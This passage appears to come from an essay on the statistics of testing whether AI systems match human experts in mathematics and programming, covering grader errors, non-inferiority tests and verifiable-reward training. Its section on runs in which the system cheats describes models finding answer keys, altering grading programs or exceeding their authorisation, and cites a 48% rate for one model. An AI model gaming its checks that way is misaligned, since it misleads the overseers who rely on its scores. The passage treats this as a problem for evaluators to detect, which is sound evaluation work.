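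The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki contributed a problem to FrontierMath that, as NDTV reports, took him nearly 20 years to develop and has a 13-page solution. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 became the first model to solve it, and Naskręcki wrote that the solution "feels almost human". The model had succeeded in one of 11 attempts. Taking 1/11 as its true chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 11 attempts is

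1 − (10/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.65

So a model that fails this problem ten times out of eleven would still probably have produced the headline. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row would be less than 1%. One success also gives only a rough estimate of p, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.

Epoch AI had also run GPT-5.4 ten extra times on all of Tier 4, which gave the model many chances at a rare success. If ten problems each have a 2% chance of being solved per attempt, a model that attempts all of them 11 times will solve about two on average. Solving one was impressive because no earlier model had done so, but it shows only that the model can sometimes solve such a problem.

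Applying the pass@k formula to a benchmark's average score would be a mistake, because some problems are much harder than others. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath 32 times.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted from the 29% average | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 46% |

The prediction assumes that GPT-5 has a 29% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, but it solved some problems almost every time and others never. Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave the model 100 more attempts at each, and it solved none. Testers should therefore calculate each measure separately for each task and then average the results.

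*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a Google team, measured the gap between single and repeated success on simple tasks. Its benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly in a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. When success had to be consistent across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

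Some of this drop is expected, because a system that succeeds 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also selected for questions that AI gets wrong, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Because of this selection, and because 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, the results do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But an average of 97% does not mean that a model can do these tasks unsupervised.

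People make slips too, so a claim about a system's reliability needs human figures for comparison. Testers can't give someone the same question four times, because the person will remember the first answer. They can instead write four variants of the question and give all four to both people and systems.

### Graders and their errors

Every grader can accept bad work and reject good work.

| Grader | Can wrongly accept | Can wrongly reject |
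|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A correct answer with bad reasoning, or a lucky guess | A correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | Code that fails on inputs nobody tested | Correct code that differs from what the tests expect |
| Proof assistant | A valid proof of the wrong statement | A correct proof that nobody has fully formalised |
| Blinded experts | Polished work with a hidden error | Good work in an unfamiliar style |
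| AI grader | Long, confident or familiar-sounding answers | Unusual solutions that it fails to follow |

Exact answers are easy to grade, but grading them doesn't check how the system reached them. In Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report he produced with an AI coding tool, the one correct attempt got its answer from code rather than a derivation. The model's output described this answer as "our best guess". Three of the failed attempts estimated the number and were 6.4–6.8% too high. Exact-answer grading correctly accepted the right answer and rejected these estimates, but journal reviewers would also have wanted a proof.

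The checking program can also be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 staff found a mistake in the grader for one problem and had to regrade earlier answers. The regrading showed that GPT-5.2 Pro was among the models that had solved the problem.

Test suites accept incorrect code surprisingly often. Liu, Xia and colleagues measured this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) by expanding the tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, about 80-fold. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. Test suites can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

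A proof assistant such as Lean is the strictest of these graders, but testers still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one and that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author fill a gap with a placeholder or add a new axiom, so an automatic check has to rule out both. A mathematician's correct handwritten proof also scores nothing until somebody translates it into Lean. If the system has to submit Lean proofs and the people don't, both need the same expert referees for the parts that Lean can't check.

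### Professionals judging unlabelled work

Much professional work has no single correct answer, so OpenAI had experts grade the work in GDPval, its 2025 benchmark covering 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design, and completed them. AI models then did the same tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the results without being told which came from a person, and judged whether the model's work was better, as good or worse.

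On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as or better than the professional 47.6% of the time. This figure counts every tie in the model's favour, so a score near 50% does not indicate parity. If two equally good workers each won 40% of comparisons and tied the other 20%, both would score 60% by this measure. A fairer summary counts each tie as half a win, which gives both of them 50%.

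The comparison also favoured people, because the professionals had written the tasks they were solving and knew exactly what they wanted. But the tasks included all the necessary information, so the models never had to find out what a vague client meant. The judges could probably also recognise some of the models by their style, so the comparison may not have been completely blind.

Agreement between graders in GDPval indicates how far expert judgment can be trusted. Two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's AI grader agreed with human judges almost as often, 66% of the time. But experts' disagreements partly cancel out over many tasks, while a single AI grader may have the same bias on all of them. If it gives higher scores to the style of models like itself, for instance, grading more tasks will not correct the bias. Testers who use an AI grader should have experts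 regrade a random sample of its decisions on both people's work and the system's.

### Runs in which the system cheats

A capable system may get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or changing the program that grades it. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond what they are authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's figures for its own models, so outside testers should still read the records of each run.

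How testers count runs in which the system cheats can change the result. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20, while the human baseline is 65%.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60% |
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count them as successes | 80% |

Tasks on which the system cheated should count as failures in the main score, because examiners would treat a person who cheated the same way. Leaving them out is too generous, since a system is more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve, so the remaining tasks will be easier than the original set. Testers can publish the other two figures alongside the main score, but they have to choose the rule before they see the results.

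The testers also have to define what counts as cheating and give the human participants the same instructions as the system. Searching the web or trying another shortcut is cheating only if the rules forbid it. If the testers accidentally left the answers accessible, they should remove that access and rerun the affected tasks.

A developer can cheat too, for instance by preparing a system for the private tasks. ARC Prize investigates suspected violations and can remove a result from its leaderboard, publicly declare it invalid, and bar the developer from future tests.

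## Deciding from the scores

Suppose a system solves 63% of the tasks in a mathematics test, and experts solve 58% on average. The system leads by five points, but with other tasks or experts it might have led by ten, or trailed. Before testers see the scores, they need to choose a rule for deciding whether the system is human-level.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Testers start by calculating a difference for each task: the system's result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) minus the share of experts who solved it. If the system solves a task that 70% of the experts solved, the difference is +0.30. If it fails a task that 40% of them solved, the difference is −0.40. In this example the differences average +0.05, which is the five-point lead, and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 0.45. With n tasks, the 95% confidence interval for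 the lead is

0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.45 ÷ √n

This is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. It runs from −1.2 to +11.2 points with 200 tasks, and from −7.5 to +17.5 points with 50.

Both intervals include zero, so by the usual convention neither difference is statistically significant. The 50-task result is consistent with the system being anywhere from seven points worse than the experts to seventeen points better, so it doesn't establish that they are equally good.

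A test may show no significant difference between a system and experts because it has too few tasks. If the system were really ten points worse than the experts, a 50-task test would still show no significant difference about 65% of the time, and a ten-task test about 89% of the time. If that result counted as matching the experts, a company could improve its chances by testing on fewer tasks.

In Epoch AI's 2025 mathematics competition, OpenAI's o4-mini-medium led the average team by about half a problem out of 23, or 2.6 points. If the standard deviation was also 0.45, the interval for that lead runs from about −16 to +21 points. "Roughly a tie" describes those scores fairly, but they are very weak evidence that the model and the teams were equally able.

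### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. They choose a margin, the largest shortfall they are willing to accept, and the new drug passes only if the data rule out anything worse. For an AI system the rule is

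lower confidence bound of (system − human) > −margin

With a margin of five points, the system passes the 200-task test, because the lower end of the interval, −1.2, is above −5. It does not pass the 50-task test, where the scores are the same but the lower end is −7.5. The second result is inconclusive, because testers could call the system worse than the experts by more than the margin only if the whole interval lay below −5.

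A weak system will rarely pass this test by luck. One that is really ten points worse than the experts would pass a 50-task test about three times in a thousand. But a system exactly as good as the experts would pass the 200-task test only about 35% of the time, because it would have to outscore them by at least 1.2 points. The testers would need about 640 tasks to give it an 80% chance of passing. If they accepted a shortfall of ten points, 160 tasks would be enough, so a tester with a small budget has a reason to prefer a wide margin.

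Whether two scores count as equivalent can depend on the margin allowed. *Humains-Junior* (2025) compared a small language model with GPT-4o on 500 questions. GPT-4o led by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −2.5 to +4.1, so the two models count as equivalent with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three.

One way to choose a margin is to measure how much experts differ from one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborn babies, and uses the smallest bound it obtains. This is reasonable because hospitals already accept such differences between their own staff. Margins in medicine can be very narrow. *SIFTING* (2026), on a system that determines the stage of lung tumours from written reports, replaced one human reader on a panel with the AI and allowed the panel's agreement to fall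 by only 0.5%.

The seizure study also checked its decision rules by testing whether experts passed and non-experts failed. Mathematicians could do the same by testing doctoral students as if they were the system. If the students are rated "non-inferior" to professors, the margin is too wide or the tasks are too easy.

An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it also sets an upper limit, so a system can fail by being much better than people. Feigenbaum's imitation game had the same fault. For this reason, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, prefer non-inferiority when the question is whether AI can replace people.

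### Allowing for differences between experts

The calculation so far treats 58% as the exact average of all experts, but it comes from the particular experts who took the test. Suppose that individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that this variation is independent of the variation between tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the lead, is then

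√(0.45² ÷ tasks + 0.15² ÷ experts)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

| Tasks | Experts | 95% interval for the lead (points) | Passes with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Variation ignored | −7.5 to +17.5 | No |
| 200 | Variation ignored | −1.2 to +11.2 | Yes |
| 200 | 10 | −6.2 to +16.2 | No |
| 200 | 30 | −3.2 to +13.2 | Yes |

More tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage of experts. With ten experts and an unlimited number of tasks, the lower bound would still be −4.3. If the system and the experts had scored the same, the testers would need at least 35 experts, however many tasks they used.

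The result also depends on the confidence level. With 200 tasks and ten experts, the lower bound of a 90% interval is −4.4, so the system would pass. Omar and colleagues use this more lenient level, while many other researchers use the stricter one, so testers have to announce the confidence level along with the margin.

These figures also assume that people and the system attempted the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing AI models question by question, and the same reasoning applies to comparing a system with people. Tasks that are hard for one side tend to be hard for the other, so some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If the two sides attempted different tasks, each would need about 320 to match the precision of 200 shared tasks, assuming that the share of experts who solve a task has a standard deviation of 0.30.

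The tasks must also be independent. If 200 tasks are 50 problems in four near-identical versions, they provide little more evidence than 50 tasks would. Mistakes in calculating uncertainty seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. In the 200-task example without expert variation, a 40% understatement would mean that the true lower bound was −5.4 instead of −1.2, so the system should not have passed.

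A confidence interval also covers only the kind of task that the testers sampled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes ways to estimate this uncertainty. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized" accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. A claim about a whole field needs generalized accuracy. If all 200 tasks come from number theory, even a narrow interval does not apply to topology.

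### How many experts a percentile claim needs

Claims about percentiles require testing far more experts than claims about averages. Suppose the system outscores 27 of 30 experts. Its estimated percentile is the 90th, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions in small samples, runs from about 74% to 97%. The system may outscore three-quarters of all such experts or nearly all of them. If it had outscored 270 of 300, the interval would run from 86% to 93%.

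Even if a system beat all 30 experts, the lower bound of its interval would be only 89%. To put the whole interval above the 90th percentile, testers need at least 35 experts, and the system has to beat all of them. For the 99th percentile, it has to beat all of 381 experts, and few branches of mathematics could supply that many.

Luck in individual scores adds further uncertainty. An expert who would solve 65% of a very large set of tasks will typically score three or four points above or below that on a test of 200. The system's 63% could therefore beat the score of an expert who is slightly better. An average over 30 experts is less affected, because their good and bad luck partly cancel out.

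### Item-response models and ceiling effects

If each expert attempts a different random subset of the tasks, raw scores are hard to compare. One mathematician might solve two of four hard problems, and another might solve three of four easy ones. Item-response models, which psychologists use for exams, estimate the ability of every participant and the difficulty of every task together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used version with two parameters for each task:

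P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the participant's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger participants from weaker ones. A participant whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a is 1 for every problem, and b is 2 for the hard ones and −1 for the easy ones, solving half of the hard problems corresponds to an ability of 2, while solving three-quarters of the easy ones corresponds to 0.1. The mathematician with the lower score is therefore probably stronger, although four problems each is very little evidence.

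*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* suggests such models as a better way to combine results than simple addition. They work only if the tasks have roughly the same relative difficulty for everyone, which may not hold between people and AI systems. For example, long calculations may be trivial for an AI system and diagrams nearly impossible, while people find the two equally hard. Psychologists use the term differential item functioning when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of success on the same task.

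*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for the same effect between language versions of AI benchmarks. It linked the scales using anchors, which were the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, then checked which other questions behaved differently. Testers could use anchors in the same way to compare people with AI systems, though they would need results from many systems.

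*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that human and machine scores can be validly compared only if the test measures the same thing in both. This objection is very strong for the paper's main example, a personality test, because questionnaire answers matter only as signs of something else. It is also strong against using a single ability figure θ for people and machines. It has less force against comparing the share of tasks solved, because a correct proof is useful in itself, however the system found it. Testers can therefore base the verdict on the simple difference between human and system scores on the same tasks. Item-response models are more useful for finding the tasks on which people and the system differ most.

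These models cannot correct for a test that is too easy. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) points out that estimates of a question's difficulty become unreliable when nearly everyone answers it correctly. This ceiling effect also weakens the non-inferiority test. Suppose the experts score 98% and the system scores 95%. With a five-point margin and enough tasks, the system passes, although it makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the experts.

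A test that is too hard is even worse. If the experts solve none of 200 open conjectures, a system that also solves none will pass, because every task-level difference is zero and the interval has no width. Testers can guard against both problems by requiring in advance that the experts score in the middle of the range and that people with less training do clearly worse.

### The alternative annotator test

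Some work has no correct answer apart from what competent people agree on, such as judging how clearly a proof is explained. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, published a rule for deciding when a language model can replace people who make such judgments. The model and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The testers then follow these steps:

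1. Leave out one person, and check on each item whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model wins against that person.
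4. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests, and accept the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance reflects the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that, out of 100 items, an expert agrees better with the others on 18, the model agrees better on 10, and they tie on 72. The expert then does at least as well as the model on 90% of items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 82%. The model wins with an allowance of 0.2 but not with 0.15.

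That may be sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for experts, but it is much too generous for a claim of human-level performance, because the expert did better on nearly twice as many items as the model. It also helps the model most against the people who are hardest to match. A tester who borrows the procedure should set ε by how much loss of quality is acceptable and ignore cost.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of them with simple instructions, and on nine with better prompting. Omar and colleagues later adapted the test for cases in which different people label different items. Their version repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and compares agreement within the two panels. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%, so agreement may fall from 0.80 to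 0.78, or from 0.40 to 0.34. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method.

Both versions reward agreement with other people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal model under their rule always gives the majority's answer. A model that is right when most people are wrong therefore loses marks. The rule could help testers decide whether an AI can grade explanations, but it is a poor way to judge proofs, because a referee or a proof assistant can establish whether a proof is correct.

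### What an average hides

A system can pass on average and still be unable to do part of the job. In one of the data sets that Calderon and colleagues used, people and models rated pictures of skin lesions. A dermatologist needs to judge both colour and shape. The models passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranked AI tools against 29 teams in a data-science competition and found similar gaps. Scores ran from near 0 for the worst entry to 1 for the best, and the overall score was the average over six industries. One tool, Julius AI, scored 0.382 overall, which would have put it 11th, but it scored 0.584 in healthcare and only 0.132 in retail banking. The overall ranking also overstates how well the AI tools did against the teams. The median team scored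 only 0.156, which suggests that many teams skipped challenges and got zero for them. The teams could also use AI, so their scores were not a purely human baseline.

The running example could hide the same kind of gap. Suppose its 200 tasks consist of 40 from each of five branches of mathematics. If the task-level standard deviation is again 0.45, the 95% interval for each branch is about 14 points either way.

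| Branch | System | Experts | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80% | 60% | +20 | +6 to +34 | Pass |
| Number theory | 75% | 58% | +17 | +3 to +31 | Pass |
| Analysis | 70% | 57% | +13 | −1 to +27 | Pass |
| Combinatorics | 55% | 60% | −5 | −19 to +9 | Inconclusive |
| Topology | 35% | 55% | −20 | −34 to −6 | Worse than the experts |
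| **All** | **63%** | **58%** | **+5** | **−1 to +11** | **Pass** |

This system counts as human-level in mathematics under a rule based on the overall average, but not under a rule that requires it to pass in every branch. Most topologists would agree with the second result.

But the stricter rule is almost impossible to satisfy with so few tasks. A system exactly as good as the experts in every branch would have about a 10% chance of passing in any one branch and about a 1 in 80,000 chance of passing in all five. Testers would need hundreds of tasks in each branch to make the rule workable.

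A rule that requires less testing combines the non-inferiority test on the overall average with a minimum score in each branch, such as no more than 15 points below the experts' score. A system equal to the experts everywhere would meet all five minimums about 92% of the time. One that was really 20 points worse in topology would meet the topology minimum about a quarter of the time, so this rule catches large gaps fairly well but rarely catches small ones. It is probably the best compromise for most claims about a whole field.

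Testers should also stop a developer from choosing which branch to report after seeing the scores. Suppose a test covers 20 branches, and a system is exactly five points worse than experts in each. It has a 2.5% chance of passing in any one branch, but about a 40% chance of passing in at least one. If it passes in one, the developer could announce human-level performance in that branch alone.

### Searching for tasks the system fails

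A test can include only the kinds of task that its makers thought of. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, therefore proposed a second stage in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. After a system has matched people on a very broad set of tests, others look for examples where "people can clearly, typically do this, but the machine fails". If they cannot find any, Legg would say that AGI has probably arrived. He later made the search more demanding by proposing that teams have months to search and full access to every detail of the system, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

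Legg was describing general intelligence, but the search is easier to organise in one field. Topologists could look for routine topology problems that the system gets wrong, and programmers could look for ordinary repairs that it can't make. The word "typically" rules out problems that only their author can solve, so other experts have to try each candidate before it counts. The searchers also have to repeat the task, in case the system failed by chance.

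Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation uses a similar criterion without the preliminary test. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's representative said that AGI exists when people can no longer find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. By this reasoning, Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI did not make OpenAI's o3 an AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks (the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remarks on his blog). The criterion has no end point, since someone may always find another problem. Legg's version at least lets the organisers set a search period and announce a result.

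A search that finds no failures is a different kind of evidence from a perfect score on a random sample. Suppose testers draw 100 tasks at random from the routine problems in a field, and the system solves them all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of solving all 100 would be (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks.

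The rule assumes that every problem had the same chance of selection, so it does not apply to tasks that an adversary picks. A system that fails one routine problem in a thousand will solve all 100 problems in a random sample about 90% of the time. But if there are a million such problems, it fails a thousand of them, and a determined searcher needs to find only one. The searchers also cannot estimate a failure rate from their own attempts. If the system solves all 100 problems they try, they may have tested variations of the same idea and left a whole branch untested. A system that fails 20 of them may still almost never fail on ordinary work, because the searchers chose problems they expected it to fail.

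Taken literally, the search also requires more than human-level performance. Given months, colleagues could surely find routine problems that most mathematicians can solve but a particular competent professor can't. Testers could run a shorter search against a few human experts to learn how many failures to expect from a person, and compare the system's failures with that number instead of with zero.

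When the searchers find a failure, testers next measure how much it matters. If the system misreads one kind of diagram, for example, they can write 50 new problems with such diagrams, give them to the system and to experts, and estimate how often such diagrams come up in the field. A weakness that affects one problem in ten thousand hardly changes the verdict, but if it affects a fifth of everyday topology, the developer has to withdraw the claim or restrict it to the rest of mathematics.

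## Why mathematics and programming are plausible first cases

There are four reasons to expect AI to reach human level in mathematics and programming before most other fields. A program can check much of the work, which helps developers train a system. The same check lets a system try many answers and keep one that passes. The work is text, and there are large public archives of it to learn from. AI companies also gain directly from automating code. Other fields share some of these advantages, and comparing the fields helps show which advantages matter.

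### Training on answers that a program can check

Language models first learn to predict text, so at this stage they mostly imitate what people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model then learns from answers it writes itself. Each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. A reward is verifiable if it comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become a major new stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

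The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason without worked examples from people. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic, or 512 answers in all.
2. A program marked every answer. In mathematics it compared the final result with the answer key, and in coding it ran the program on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that set out the reasoning in the required format.
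3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question: A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
4. It made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model could change at once.

If four of the 16 answers are right and all follow the format, each right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer's score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model already solves some of the time.

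DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, which produced about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent five minutes marking each one would need more than 200 working years. During training, the model's success rate on the AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's score. But the reward for mathematics was based only on the final answer, so a lucky guess earned as much as a sound derivation.

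Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids that weakness by using Lean instead of an answer key. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. It lost a point for every step in a proof, so shorter proofs scored higher. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

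In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that a program can grade only because somebody already knows the answer, such as competition questions with an answer key. Lean statements are of the first kind, so a system can practise on statements that nobody has proved.

### Searching with the same check

An automatic check also helps after training, because a system can generate many candidates and discard those that fail. The table shows how much this helps, using AlphaProof's success rates on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

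| Average computing per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra training was practice on variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. Results improved, but the result in the last row took 360,000 times as much computing as the one in the first.

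At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of this practice on each. Experts had translated the problems into Lean. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

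Lean checks proofs equally strictly in every branch of mathematics, yet with extra training AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory and only 20.3% in combinatorics. Reliable checking therefore can't fully explain AlphaProof's success. Known techniques may have covered number theory better.

Search is riskier in programming than in mathematics because software tests miss errors. If 1% of a system's attempts are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests, half of the programs that pass will be wrong. More attempts won't change that proportion, so better tests would help more than a longer search.

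Google's AlphaEvolve uses search to improve solutions to single problems, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that such a system can "overfit" without harm, because people want the solution to that one problem and don't care whether the method works elsewhere. Search is therefore a good way to produce spectacular results, but those results are poor evidence of how well the system would do on the field's other problems.

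### Wei's and Karpathy's arguments

Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and researchers would need years to test a diet that anyone can invent in a minute. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or thorough tests in advance.

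From this Wei derives "verifier's law". The ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
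- The check can rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Formal proofs have the first four properties, and programs with good tests come close. Both usually lack the fifth, since each attempt passes or fails, but the pass rate over many attempts gives a graded score. A new mathematical definition, whose value may stay unclear for years, has almost none of these properties.

Wei can't justify the word "proportional", since he gives no unit for measuring how verifiable a task is. The prediction is also hard to refute, because a defender can say that any task AI has not solved is unsolvable. It is easier to test the weaker claim that AI improves sooner at tasks whose solutions are easy to check than at similar tasks whose solutions are hard to check. The case for mathematics and programming requires only this weaker claim.

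Karpathy made a related argument in November 2025, based on how far an AI can practise a task. In the part that Willison (2025) quotes, he says the system must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward. In the rest, reposted on MarketNews, he says that when a task lacks these features, ability has to come from generalisation, meaning that skill learned on other tasks carries over, or from imitating people, which he considers weaker. He therefore expects AI to improve quickly at mathematics and code, possibly beyond the best experts, and more slowly at creative work, strategic work and tasks that need common sense.

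By 2026 Karpathy had added to this account. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports that Karpathy thinks AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order. Karpathy also stresses developers' choices, citing the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to what the company included in the training data. A program could check chess moves just as easily before that jump, so checkability alone had not been enough to produce it.

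### Text, archives and money

Mathematicians and programmers produce text, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts at their work without waiting for anything in the physical world. A robot learning to load a dishwasher has to practice on a real one or in an imperfect simulation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

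Public archives supply both examples and practice problems. AlphaProof first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. It also needed the million problems that became its training set. A chess program can generate endless practice from one starting position, but Hubert and colleagues explain that a theorem-proving system needs a large and varied supply of statements.

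Like mathematicians and programmers, lawyers and historians work in text and have enormous archives, but no program can decide whether a legal strategy was wise or an explanation of a war is right. If text and archives were enough to explain AI's progress in mathematics, AI should be about as advanced in law and history.

The financial motive applies mainly to programming. An AI company employs programmers, so a better coding system reduces its costs as well as earning money from customers. The blogger dsebastien, in *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling*, reports that Karpathy's 2026 formula multiplies verifiability by the developers' attention, the coverage of the data and the economic value of the task. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is best read as a list of relevant factors. Proofs in pure mathematics have few buyers, and developers probably work on them because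 they are hard, easy to mark and possibly useful for improving general reasoning.

### Do these fields lead, or are they only easier to score?

The checks that help developers train a system also make its work easy to score. Testers can measure progress in mathematics and programming every week but seldom measure it elsewhere, so AI may seem further ahead in these two fields than it is. If an AI were equally good at ten kinds of work but only two were easy to test, people would hear about record scores in those two.

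Wei notes that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most benchmarks are easy to verify, which he takes as support for his law. But he also observes that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly tested AI on tasks where his law predicts success, and they know much less about how it does on others. Margondai and colleagues likewise find that AI has passed expert baselines mainly on "bounded, well-specified, evaluable" tasks. Either Wei's law or the selection of benchmarks could explain this pattern.

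Testers could separate them by applying the same expensive method to every field. Blinded experts would grade work by professionals and by the AI system in mathematics, programming, law and history, without any automatic check. If the system compared as well with lawyers as with mathematicians, mathematics' apparent lead would come from measurement. If it matched the mathematicians but fell far behind the lawyers, the lead would be real. Within mathematics, testers could use the same method to compare the system's results on proofs with its results on conjectures or explanations.

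*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same tests. GPT-4 scored lower in mathematics than in general knowledge and in reading and writing, but GPT-5 did not. Because the tests were the same, ease of scoring can't explain why mathematics caught up. The evidence is modest, because several other abilities improved about as much and the mathematics test was easy enough for GPT-5 to get full marks.

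### Time horizons across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks from different fields. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success (leaving out lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions) is

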